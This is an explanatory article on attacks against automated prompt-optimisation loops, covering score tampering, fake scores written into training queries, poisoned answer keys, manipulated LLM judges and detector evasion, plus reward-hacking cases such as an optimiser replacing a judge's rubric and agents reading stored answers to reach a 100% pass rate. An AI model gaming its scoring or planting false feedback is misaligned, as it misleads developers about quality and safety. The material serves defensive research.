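# Reward-signal manipulation in automated prompt tuning, and lightweight defences such as highlighting

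## How automated prompt tuning works and where its feedback comes from

Automated prompt tuning, which researchers usually call automatic prompt optimisation, uses one language model to rewrite the instructions given to another. Those instructions are mostly a system prompt, the text a developer places before every user request to set the task, tone and limits. Small changes in its wording can affect a model's performance considerably, and finding the right wording by hand is slow. Retraining the model costs more and is often impossible, because many of the strongest models are available only through a paid interface, without access to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers therefore use a program that tries a prompt, scores the answers, and has a language model use the scores to write a better prompt.

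Because the instructions are revised according to the scores, anyone who can influence the scores, or write text that the rewriting model takes for a score, can affect the instructions without access to any model's weights. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, examined automated prompt tuning as a security problem in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* They knew of no earlier systematic study of it.

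### One round of the loop

The target model is the model whose system prompt is being revised. It answers queries, which are the user requests used as training data. The evaluator is whatever scores those answers. The prompt optimiser, which consists of a second language model and the program around it, rewrites the system prompt.

Each round begins with a batch of queries, which the target model answers under the current system prompt. The first system prompt can be as simple as "You are a helpful assistant", which Zhao and colleagues started from. The evaluator then scores the answers. It may be a reward model (a model that assigns a number to the quality of an answer), a general language model acting as judge, a comparison with a stored correct answer (the reference answer), or a group of people. Next, the program combines the queries, answers and scores with the current system prompt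 and a statement of the goal, and sends this text to the prompt optimiser, which returns a new system prompt. The path that scores and comments take from the evaluator to the optimiser is the feedback channel.

Some programs adopt the new prompt at once. Others use a validation gate, which accepts the new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one on separate validation data. Then the next round starts. Zhao and colleagues ran fifty rounds of ten queries each, using GPT-4.1 both to answer the queries and to rewrite the prompt.

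Suppose a public library tunes an assistant for its help desk. An invented batch of two might reach the optimiser like this:

```
Current system prompt: You are a helpful assistant.
Goal: make the answers more helpful. Scores run from 0 to 10.

Item 1
Query: How do I renew a book I borrowed last week?
Answer: You can renew most books online.
Score: 4

Item 2
Query: Is the reading room open on Sunday?
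Answer: Yes, from 10 to 4. Bring your library card, because
the street door stays locked at weekends.
Score: 9

Write an improved system prompt.
```

A competent optimiser can infer from this that practical detail raises the score, and it may add a line telling the assistant to give exact steps, opening hours and anything the visitor should bring. The 9 at the end came from the evaluator and the 10 a few lines above it came from the target model, but the optimiser receives both as text in the same string. Only the word "Score" and its position distinguish them, and a member of the public could type that word too. The fake reward attack exploits this ambiguity by writing a made-up score into a query. Conventional training has no such ambiguity, because the error reaches the update rule as a separate number, and no wording inside a training example can pass for it.

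### From feedback to an edit: TextGrad and Trace

Optimisers differ in what they do between reading the batch and writing the new prompt. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, took their pattern from the training of neural networks, where an algorithm works backwards from the error and computes a gradient, that is, the direction in which to shift each weight so that the error shrinks. TextGrad keeps the backward order and puts written criticism where the numbers were. For a simple system the forward half looks like this:

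Prediction = LLM(Prompt + Question)

Evaluation = LLM(Evaluation instruction + Prediction)

Here "+" joins two pieces of text and LLM(…) is one call to a language model. Three further calls run in the other direction:

1. The model sees the prediction and its evaluation, and explains how the prediction should change. In the notation of the paper this criticism is ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction.
2. It sees the prompt, the prediction and the criticism from the first call, and explains how the prompt should change. This is ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt, and the step from one criticism to the other stands in for the chain rule of calculus.
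3. It sees the prompt and the criticism of the prompt, and writes a new prompt that takes the criticism in.

When a batch contains several queries, the program concatenates the criticisms. If the evaluator returns only a score, the first call has to infer the reason for it, so much of what reaches the prompt is the model's speculation about why an answer scored well.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite the instructions given to the cheaper GPT-3.5. The tuning ran for twelve rounds of three examples each, with a validation check that each new prompt had to pass. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics. The evaluator in these runs had the reference answers. The method has no built-in check on whether a criticism is true, a gap that *TextualVerifier* (2025) points out and tries to fill.

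Trace, by contrast, gives the optimiser a record of the program's run. It logs each step as a workflow runs, then keeps only the steps that connect the adjustable parts to the output. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) formats this record like a short computer program, with the intermediate values filled in, the adjustable variable listed near the end and the feedback on the last line. In the paper's toy example, x is −1, a method that flips its sign and scales it gives 2, adding 1 gives 3, and multiplying the two results gives 6. The feedback is "Output should be larger." A language model can infer from the record that x has to go down, whereas without it the model would have to try values blindly.

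OptoPrime, the Trace optimiser, reasons and makes its edit in a single model call, while TextGrad needs more calls as the workflow gets longer. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two on TextGrad's own tasks, accuracy was about equal (89.4% against 89.2% on object counting) and OptoPrime took about a third of the time. They could not quite reproduce the published TextGrad figures with the released code, so differences of a few points between papers in this field deserve little weight.

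Trace is relevant to defenders because it accepts many kinds of feedback, including scores, error messages, console output and user remarks. The default instruction to the optimiser is "Follow the feedback."

### Earlier optimisers and GEPA

The idea slightly predates these two systems. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2023) had a language model generate candidate instructions and kept the ones that scored best. OPRO (2024) showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. DSPy (2023) treats a chain of model calls as a program and tunes the prompts and worked examples inside it to maximise a measure the developer specifies.

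GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a recent method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single one. Each round, it picks a parent from the prompts that do best on at least one validation example, runs it on a small batch, and collects a score and text explaining that score, such as a compiler's error message or the part of a marking scheme that the answer failed. A language model reads all this and rewrites the prompt. If the new version beats its parent on the same batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set that decides the final choice. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. GEPA is appealing because it achieves such gains from so few examples, but using few examples also gives each one more influence. Since the same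 measure scores both the small batch and the validation set, a corrupted evaluator would mislead both tests.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, list GEPA among the methods most similar to their own tool, RFDPO, in which GPT-5 revises the prompts of smaller models. After each revision, RFDPO gives GPT-5 the questions that have newly become right or wrong, along with the responses and reference answers. It does not use validation scores to accept or reject prompts between rounds, but picks the prompt with the highest validation score at the end. In the 17 runs that returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on validation data and by 5.2 on questions not used in tuning. Validation accuracy rose in twelve of those runs, but in three of the twelve, accuracy fell on the unused questions. A higher validation score is therefore weaker evidence of a better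 prompt than it seems, even when nobody has manipulated the feedback.

### Does the feedback work like a gradient?

If written feedback behaved like a gradient, false feedback should push the prompt the wrong way and performance should fall. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by falsifying the answer key. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and three sets of problems: graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each run used 30 training questions in ten batches of three. In the falsified runs, the optimiser received a wrong reference answer for every question. This was the next option in the list for science questions, a random answer for the puzzles, and the true result shifted by a random number of up to ten for arithmetic.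 The team ran each configuration 30 times if it had no validation gate and five times if it had one.

The false answers did no measurable harm. In the twelve main comparisons between a correct and a falsified key, the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the key made no difference) was about 0.2, far above the team's threshold of 0.0125. Leaving out the reference answers did hurt performance on Web of Lies, but on no other task and only in runs without a gate. The optimiser also did not overfit, as a network would when trained too long on too little data. After 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same as after the first pass, and when the key was false, the model did not learn the false answers.

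Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that tuning mostly teaches the format of the task and general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short, and seldom anything from a particular question. The result is firmer for the ungated runs than for the gated ones. The test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in the 30 ungated runs but only a 12% chance in the five gated runs, so it could have missed a sizeable loss in the gated runs. They also used only one model, and they note that earlier work on older models found steady improvement over many rounds, while they found a quick plateau.

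An optimiser that looks for general lessons will find none in a scrambled answer key, because the errors have no consistent direction. Corrupted feedback can do harm when it leans the same way in every item. In one series of runs in the same paper, a second language model acted as critic and scored the answers without seeing the reference answers. The target model had replied "unknown" to a batch of liar puzzles, and the critic marked these replies wrong. In at least one case the critic was mistaken, because the status of one of the characters really was impossible to determine. The next call turned the criticism into a claim that such puzzles always have a definite solution. Within a few rounds, the system prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" too early because the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

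The claim is false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in this data set. The prompt came from a run with a validation gate. The gate is designed to measure accuracy on the validation data, so a false rule that raises accuracy passes.

There is another reason to doubt how much the gate protects. In a follow-up on the same puzzles, Melcer and colleagues compared 40 runs without a gate with sets of 15 runs in which the gate chose among one to five candidate prompts. The gated runs did significantly better than the ungated ones with five candidates, but not with one. At least in this configuration, the benefit seems to come more from choosing among several candidates than from rejecting bad prompts.

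There is also some evidence that newer optimisers pick up more from individual examples than the falsified-key experiment suggests. As a diagnostic, Mitra and Mahmud used the test questions as feedback for their optimiser, and test accuracy was 95.3%, against 73.4% when they held those questions back. The prompt must have included something specific to the questions. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since the models, tasks and form of feedback all differ, but a defender should probably not assume that the optimiser will ignore details in individual examples.

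### Who supplies the queries, the scores and the answers

In research code, the developer usually supplies all the inputs for tuning from a public benchmark. Tools meant for wider use get these inputs from more sources, including models.

Promptomatix, an open-source tool from Salesforce, goes furthest in that direction. The user describes a task in ordinary language. According to Murthy, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a strong "teacher" model then identifies the type of task and generates the training examples, and language models also choose the measure of success. Users can comment on the generated examples, or select a passage of the finished prompt and say what is wrong with it. Another model, acting as judge, reads the prompt, the input data and the error logs, and writes its own suggestions. The default mode skips the scored loop and asks the teacher model once for a better prompt, while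 a second mode runs one of the DSPy optimisers. Murthy and colleagues mention that Anthropic and Google also offer prompt-optimisation tools.

| Tool | Queries | Scores and comments | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Benchmark training sets | Exact match, or a language model comparing answers; criticism from GPT-4o | From the benchmark |
| Trace (Cheng and colleagues) | Benchmark questions, or any workflow the developer runs | Automatic comparison; also error messages and users' remarks | From the benchmark, where there is one |
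| GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) | The developer's training data | A numeric measure with explanatory text; optionally written comments from human graders | Correct answers, marking schemes or unit tests stored with each example |
| Promptomatix (Murthy and colleagues) | A teacher model | Automatically chosen measures; users; a judge model | Part of the generated examples |
| RFDPO (Mitra and Mahmud) | Benchmark questions | Automatic checks; a judge model for one task | From the benchmark, and visible to the optimiser |

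Prompt tuning would be less tidy in deployment than in benchmarks, because the queries and scores may come from outside parties. Zhao and colleagues describe a vendor that tunes its system prompt on customer traffic, so an outsider can add queries to the training data by becoming a customer. For privacy reasons, the vendor's staff may see only the overall result of the tuning, not individual requests. The scores may come from a reward model hosted by another company or from paid annotators. The study presents these arrangements as realistic but does not document a particular company that uses them. The people who write the queries, run the evaluator and deploy the prompt need not know or trust one another.

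### Measuring the damage

Measuring whether tuning has made a system less safe requires a fixed set of harmful requests and a rule for deciding when a model has complied. The common choice is *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They built it because earlier tests were hard to compare, and released it with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. Its requests, some of which come with a realistic context, cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. HarmBench also includes a language model that classifies whether an answer fulfils the request. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this classifier agrees with human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does.

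The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the target model fulfils. Zhao and colleagues randomly split HarmBench into 100 requests for tuning and 300 for testing, and counted successes with the HarmBench classifier plus a few fixed rules. On this test set, an ASR of 0.07 means the model fulfilled about 21 requests. The word "attack" can mislead because the harm in these tests comes from the tuned system prompt, and the requests are direct, with no trick in the wording.

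Their main measure is the rise in ASR over the whole of the tuning:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_N) − ASR₀

ASR₀ is the rate before tuning and N is the number of rounds. The formula uses the maximum as a precaution, because there is no standard number of rounds and a developer might stop at the worst one. The maximum excludes round zero, so ΔASR is negative when every tuned prompt is safer than the original. The highest of fifty readings will be above the typical reading even if the rate only fluctuates, so a small positive ΔASR need not mean that tuning has done lasting harm.

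A second figure, the share of rounds in which the ASR rose from the round before, helps a little with this. Zhao and colleagues report it because the tuning process is partly random. A rate that drifts with no trend would rise in about half of the rounds.

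## The different ways a reward signal can be corrupted

A rise in the attack success rate (ASR) during tuning shows that the prompt has become less safe, but not why. The training queries might be harmful, the metric might reward the wrong quality, or someone might have altered the scores before they reached the prompt optimiser. These faults need different repairs and are easiest to tell apart by where they enter the tuning loop.

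In an honest round, the target model answers a query q with a text y, and the evaluator computes a score

s = E(q, y, r)

where r is the reference answer, if there is one. The prompt optimiser then reads q, y and s as one piece of text. An attacker can change q, s or r, or can place something in q or y that misleads the evaluator E. Sometimes the developer's own choice of E is the problem, and no attacker is necessary.

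### Six faults and where they enter

Harmful queries are requests for dangerous or illegal help that an outside attacker adds to the training data. The evaluator still scores each answer as usual, and the optimiser receives that score unchanged. The attacker hopes that an optimiser told to make answers more helpful will write a prompt that leads the model to help with these requests too. At the library help desk from the earlier example, someone might keep asking for other borrowers' home addresses.

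A badly chosen metric measures something accurately, but not what the developer wants. If the library scores answers only for completeness, an answer that gives a borrower's full address beats a polite refusal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a 2022 scheme by Pan and colleagues that divides such mistakes into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Broadly, the metric may give the right qualities the wrong weights, measure a stand-in for the quality that matters, or cover too narrow a range of situations. The library's score is an extreme case of misweighting because it gives privacy no weight.

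Score tampering replaces s with another number before the optimiser reads it. The attacker must control the feedback channel or the service that produces the scores. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the optimiser is told to maximise helpfulness, but a hijacked service returns a score for something else. A bare number gives little sign of what it measures, so the swap is hard for people or programs to notice.

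An attacker can deceive the evaluator so that the evaluator itself computes and delivers a wrong score. For example, a language-model judge reads the answer as text, so the answer can contain a remark addressed to the judge. An attacker can also corrupt the judge's training data or its rubric (the marking instructions it follows) in advance.

A fake reward leaves the evaluator and its score alone. The false score sits inside q, and the optimiser misreads it as real feedback.

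If the reference answer r is poisoned, the evaluator marks good answers wrong and bad ones right, even though it compares y with r correctly. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack in SkillOpt, a tool that tunes a persistent instruction file for a model. The attacker can add tasks and reference answers to the training data, as anyone might to a shared benchmark, but cannot directly change the target model, the optimiser and its prompts, the scoring code or the instruction file.

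False reference answers in the training data determine which outputs count as failures, and so what the optimiser tries to fix. False answers in the validation data determine which candidate wins, although the optimiser never sees them. In a question-answering test, poisoned training answers alone were enough to introduce a rule that remained at the end of tuning. By contrast, the errors in Melcer and colleagues' falsified answer keys were scattered and didn't favour any particular rule.

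| Fault | What the attacker must control | Component misled | How a defender could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Some of the training queries | None directly, though the optimiser may draw an unsafe lesson from real scores | Read or classify the queries |
| Badly chosen metric | Nothing | None; the evaluator accurately measures the wrong quality | Score answers of known quality and compare with the developer's own ranking |
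| Score tampering | The scoring service or the feedback channel | The prompt optimiser | Score the same answers again with a trusted copy of the evaluator |
| Deceived evaluator | Text the evaluator reads, its rubric or its training data | The evaluator | Use a different evaluator, or remove the suspect text and score again |
| Fake reward | The text of some training queries | The prompt optimiser | Look for text in the queries that imitates a score |
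| Poisoned reference answers | Some entries in the answer key | The evaluator, and the optimiser too if it sees the key | Check the key against an independent source |

Zhao and colleagues compare three attacks: harmful queries, score tampering (their "feedback manipulation") and fake rewards. Their attacker cannot access the models' weights or the optimiser's program, but controls some of the queries and, for score tampering, the scores as well. They classify fake rewards as a change to the queries because the attacker inserts them there, but fake rewards act as false feedback. Securing only the feedback channel would therefore stop score tampering but not fake rewards.

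A single sentence in a query can also cause two of these faults. If a judge model reads the query along with the answer, a fake score in the query might mislead the judge, the optimiser or both. A defender can find out which by removing the sentence and rerunning the evaluator on the same answer. If the score changes, the sentence influenced the evaluator. If the score stays the same but the optimiser writes a different prompt, the optimiser responded to the sentence itself.

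### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the optimised system itself raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without outside interference and without doing the intended task better. Amodei and colleagues gave a well-known example in 2016, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras.

In prompt tuning, the optimised system is the target model together with its changing prompt, and the prompt optimiser does the searching. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes a practical sign of trouble. Let Ĵ be the average score from the evaluator, J the quality of the work on an independent measure, and t the round. The sign is

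Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t)

so the score goes up as the work gets worse. This does not catch every case, as Wahi points out, because an exploit can also raise the score and leave quality where it was. In one production system, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that a judge model preferred. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

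*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on several months of prompt tuning for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment, describes stranger cases. It opens with an optimiser that was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A flat 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the program adopted the placeholder prompt as an improvement. In another case, agents whose true pass rate was 68% reached 100% by reading answers stored in their working environment.

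Wahi sorts eleven such failures into four classes: biased judges, faulty metrics or test programs, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking. These are one engineer's observations from test suites of 9 to 100 cases, mostly with a single run each, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The first three classes look much like the deceived evaluators, badly chosen metrics and poisoned references seen in attacks, but they arose without an attacker. A wrong entry in an answer key is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it.

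Whether a problem counts as a badly chosen metric or as reward hacking depends on viewpoint. The metric is flawed from the start, and reward hacking begins when the optimiser finds a prompt that exploits the flaw. If the optimiser never finds one, the flaw may do no harm.

Older work on reinforcement learning uses some of the same words differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. In all of these the agent does the tampering, whereas score tampering, as defined here, means that an outsider alters the score and the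 optimiser only receives the altered number.

Even without outsiders, reward hacking covers very different exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels by whether the system exploits features of the output, its representation, the evaluator or the environment. The copied vocabulary seems to belong to the first level and the stored answers to the last. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends against combining such mechanisms into one rate. It cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Both figures depend on the benchmark's tasks, so neither predicts the rate in a prompt-tuning loop.

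### A customer who means it

Suppose a company tunes its assistant's system prompt on customer ratings. A customer asks the assistant for something harmful, gets it, and gives the answer the top rating because it was what they wanted. Which of the six faults is this?

By these definitions, the case combines a harmful query with a badly chosen metric. The high rating causes most of the damage, although it is sincere and accurately measures one customer's satisfaction. The company has treated satisfaction as if it were the quality it wants. The loop contains no false information. Nobody tampered with the customer's rating, no text in the query imitates a score, and there is no reference answer to poison. The customer, who is the evaluator, has not been deceived.

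Users can also corrupt the reward signal deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with only an ordinary user's privileges, who prompts a model so that it sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes a true one, then upvotes the false one. The paper calls this feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant". When the provider later trains the model on user votes, the false claim can spread to everyone's answers. According to the paper, hundreds of such interactions are enough to inject a behaviour that generalises, with no noticeable loss on standard benchmarks. The method worked for invented facts, false financial news and insecure code.

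The experiments changed the weights of two models with about seven billion parameters. The numbers do not apply to prompt tuning, where an optimiser would receive the votes as text and might generalise from fewer of them or dismiss them as odd. However, any vendor that tunes on customer ratings still gives its customers the same two powers the attacker had, to choose the query and to rate the answer.

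If the attacker privately thinks the answer is bad, the upvote is a false report, and one could call it score tampering at the source. But the stored data would look the same if the vote were sincere. A definition that depends on sincerity is of little use to a program that receives only queries, answers and votes, which is a good reason to define the faults by what enters the loop and where.

A paid annotator's scores are easier to check than a customer's ratings, because the annotator has agreed to apply a marking guide and a second person can apply the same guide to show where the scores depart from it. A customer is only giving an opinion, so there is no guide to check it against. Checks that the ratings arrived unaltered will pass even when the ratings are misleading. The company therefore has to limit how much any customer's ratings can influence the prompt, or test the answers against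 a standard that customers do not set.

### Harmful queries under three metrics

Zhao and colleagues test harmful queries, the choice of metric and score tampering with nearly the same setup, which makes the results easier to compare. Each run has fifty rounds of ten queries and uses TextGrad with GPT-4.1 in both roles, except where the table below names Trace or GPT-5.1. All the queries come from the HarmBench requests set aside for tuning, so the tuning data contain no ordinary traffic.

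The default score is the helpfulness rating from a public reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which also rates correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhao and colleagues ran each condition once, using greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, to reduce chance variation. The version they published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026 adds a run with GPT-5.1.

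In the results, ΔASR is again the highest rate after any round minus the rate before tuning.

| Fault | Score given to the optimiser | Optimiser and models | ASR before tuning | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Helpfulness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries with another metric | Reward from the PKU-Alignment group | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
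| Harmful queries with another metric | Correctness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Score tampering | Harmfulness | TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Score tampering | Harmfulness | Trace, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Score tampering | Harmfulness | TextGrad, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The figures are those of Zhao and colleagues. Some differences are off by 0.01, presumably because of rounding.

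With the default metric, harmful queries did not make the system less safe. The starting prompt led the model to fulfil about 21 of the 300 test requests. The worst of the fifty tuned prompts led it to fulfil about 15, a small improvement that every other tuned prompt matched or exceeded. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse harmful requests. The helpfulness score still rose, from 0.55 at the start to an average of 0.61.

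The team then changed only the metric. They tried the correctness rating from the same reward model and a separate reward model from PKU-Alignment, a research group, leaving the scores unaltered in both runs. At the worst round, the target model fulfilled about 81 test requests with the correctness metric and about 72 with the PKU-Alignment metric.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems are far more sensitive to manipulated feedback than to harmful queries. This holds for the default metric. With the other two metrics, an attacker who could only submit queries would have roughly tripled the attack success rate, so the claim that harmful queries are fairly safe depends on the developer's choice of metric.

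### Why a metric might protect the system

Their explanation is that the helpfulness rating already partly measures safety. If the reward model gives a refusal of a dangerous request a higher helpfulness score than a full answer, refusals will appear near the top of the batch, and the optimiser will write a prompt that encourages them. If the metric doesn't measure safety at all, direct and detailed answers score well, and the optimiser writes a prompt that encourages them even for harmful requests.

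This fits the three results, but the optimiser's own safety training may also explain part of them. When GPT-4.1 reads ten dangerous requests in a row, it may add a line about refusing them whatever the scores are. The change came after a single batch, which somewhat supports this explanation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that an optimiser told to improve only helpfulness may still take safety into account. If the differences between the runs are real, safety training cannot be the full explanation, because the same model read the same kind of queries in all three runs and the ASR rose in two of them. However, the team did only one run per metric, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the runs were repeated.

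The team also does not directly measure how much each metric reflects safety. It treats correctness and the PKU-Alignment reward as purer measures of helpfulness, mainly on the evidence of the higher ASR. This reasoning is close to circular, because the purity of the metrics is supposed to explain the higher ASR.

A cleaner test would measure the safety in the metric before any tuning starts. For each harmful training request, a researcher would collect one refusal and one answer that complies, score both, and compute

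D = average of [s(refusal) − s(compliance)]

If the explanation is right, D should be clearly positive for the helpfulness rating and close to zero or negative for the other two. Across a larger set of metrics, those with a higher D should tend to have a lower ΔASR. The two texts in each pair would need to be similar in length and style, because both often affect reward models' scores.

A second experiment could test whether the safety rule comes from the metric or from the optimiser's own caution. The researcher would keep the queries and answers but shuffle the scores at random within each batch, so that the scores were unrelated to refusal. If the optimiser still wrote a safety rule after the first batch, the rule would have come from its own caution. If the rule disappeared, that would support Zhao and colleagues. Either result would need several runs per condition.

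Developers can lose protection that comes from the metric when someone switches to a sharper one, perhaps for a good reason such as reducing vague answers. Protection that comes from the optimiser model would survive that switch, but might not survive a change of model.

### Tampered scores

For score tampering, the team kept the harmful queries and replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score. The optimiser still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but the highest scores now went to answers that complied with dangerous requests, so it steered the prompt towards compliance. By the end of the first pass through the training data, the prompt made the metric the only basis for refusing a request. The most harmful prompt of the run told the model to ignore its safety rules altogether.

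The substitution probably works so well because the false signal is plausible. An answer that complies with a harmful request is, in a narrow sense, helpful to the person who made it, so rewarding it is consistent with the stated goal. The optimiser might have been more likely to treat a signal that rewarded nonsense as anomalous, but no run tested this.

Trace reached nearly the same peak as TextGrad, 0.53 against 0.54, even though the two optimisers edit prompts in quite different ways. This suggests that the weakness comes from their shared reliance on the score. With GPT-5.1, the ASR started below 1% and peaked at 24%. GPT-5.1 both answered the queries and rewrote the prompt, so the lower peak could reflect a target model that is less easily prompted into harmful answers, an optimiser that is less likely to write a dangerous prompt, or both.

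These peaks may also have been short. In the tampering runs the optimised score is the harmfulness score, and its starting value matches the starting ASR each time. Its average during tuning was 0.18 with TextGrad, 0.08 with Trace and 0.02 with GPT-5.1. If that average covers all fifty rounds, the Trace run stayed near its starting rate of 0.08 for most rounds and reached 0.53 only briefly. This is compatible with the share of rounds in which the ASR rose, which was 59% for both GPT-4.1 runs and 43% for GPT-5.1. A developer who stopped at a random round would then probably have got a much safer prompt than one would expect from ΔASR. But a developer who kept the highest-scoring prompt would have kept one of the least safe, because the tampered score was highest for those prompts.

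The attacker in this experiment has more power than most real attackers would, because every score in every round is false in exactly the direction that the safety test measures. The results do not show what happens when an attacker controls only a tenth of the scores. Zhao and colleagues list several other limits: single runs with no estimate of variance, one model for all but the GPT-5.1 run, and data sets that mainly measure harmful compliance and not, for example, bias or misinformation. A gap of 0.48 on 300 requests is far too large to be explained by chance in the test sample, and it appears with two optimisers, but the difference between 0.48 and 0.45 means very little.

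### Deceived evaluators

None of these experiments tried to mislead an uncompromised evaluator. Such attacks are a serious possibility when the evaluator is a general language model acting as a judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of such judges in security settings, including eight on attacks against the judges. It distinguishes attacks that corrupt the judge in advance from attacks that mislead it during evaluation.

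A reward signal can be corrupted in advance by poisoning the judge's training data. In BadJudge (Tong and colleagues, 2025), corrupting 1% of that data was enough to triple the attacker's score. Ding and colleagues (2026) edited only a judge's rubric. The judge's results on a standard benchmark stayed acceptable, but its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness tasks and up to 27.9% on harmlessness tasks. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals. A developer who borrows a rubric, reads it and checks the judge on a public benchmark could therefore miss the problem.

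During marking, the attacker manipulates the reward through the text that the judge reads. Raina and colleagues (2024) found that short phrases could inflate scores regardless of quality, and that judges giving absolute scores were easier to fool than judges comparing two answers. Tuning loops that use a fixed scoring scale therefore rely on the more vulnerable kind of judge. Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on 12 models and found that changing only the template for the judge's instructions could shift its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Tasks such as mathematics were harder to manipulate than translation, where surface features of the language count for more.

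Manipulated answers look difficult to detect. Shi and colleagues (2024) built JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer. It succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases on average against open models. They then tested three detectors. Known-answer detection gives the model a small task alongside the suspect text and raises an alarm if the model doesn't return the known answer. Perplexity detection flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and windowed perplexity detection does the same for one stretch of text at a time. Al Masoud and colleagues report that these detectors missed 40% to 100% of manipulated answers, though their summary table describes the same result as misses of 70% or more.

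All of those rates come from one study of one attack, which its designers built partly to evade perplexity checks by producing natural-looking text. They do not show that detectors in general fail this often, and a false-negative rate does not measure how many honest answers a detector would reject. In Maloyan and Namiot (2025), attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven different judge models reduced the attacks' success rate to 10% to 19%.

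An outsider would find most of these attacks harder to carry out in a tuning loop. In the judge studies, the attacker usually writes the text that the judge scores, but in prompt tuning the target model writes it. An outsider therefore has to put the misleading text in the query, if the judge reads queries, or get the target model to repeat it. Edited rubrics and poisoned judges apply more directly, since a developer may get either from someone else. The survey covers the damage a biased rubric does to models trained on the judge's preferences, but not its effect on a tuned prompt.

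The optimised system can also find such weaknesses without an attacker. Another reviewed study, by a different Zhao and co-authors (2025), tested judges that check whether an answer matches a reference. They passed responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, with no answer, in up to 80% to 90% of cases. During reinforcement learning, a model began to produce almost nothing but such openings. An outsider could exploit the same flaw, but only exploitation by the system in training is reward hacking. A prompt optimiser with the same kind of judge could learn the trick from a few high scores and write the opening phrase into the system prompt.

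## Fake rewards written into the training queries

An attacker who cannot reach the evaluator or the feedback channel can still show the prompt optimiser a false score by writing one into a query. Zhao and colleagues call this a fake reward attack. They adapted it from prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in its input data for an instruction. A fake reward is text that looks like a score and contains no instruction.

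Every training query in the experiment ended with a short score in the style of the optimiser's own feedback. Requests likely to draw a harmful answer got a 10 and low-risk requests got a 0. The setup otherwise matched the earlier run with harmful queries alone, in which the attack success rate (ASR) never rose above its starting value.

### Two scores in one batch

In an honest round, the optimiser reads a query q, the target model's answer y and the evaluator's score s. With a false score f at the end of the query, it reads q′, y′ and s′ instead:

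q′ = q + f

y′ = the target model's answer to q′

s′ = E(q′, y′, r)

As before, E is the evaluator and r is the reference answer, if there is one. The attacker supplies only the query and the f at the end of it. The evaluator computes s′ as usual and the feedback channel delivers it unaltered, so the attacker doesn't need to access the reward model or see a real score.

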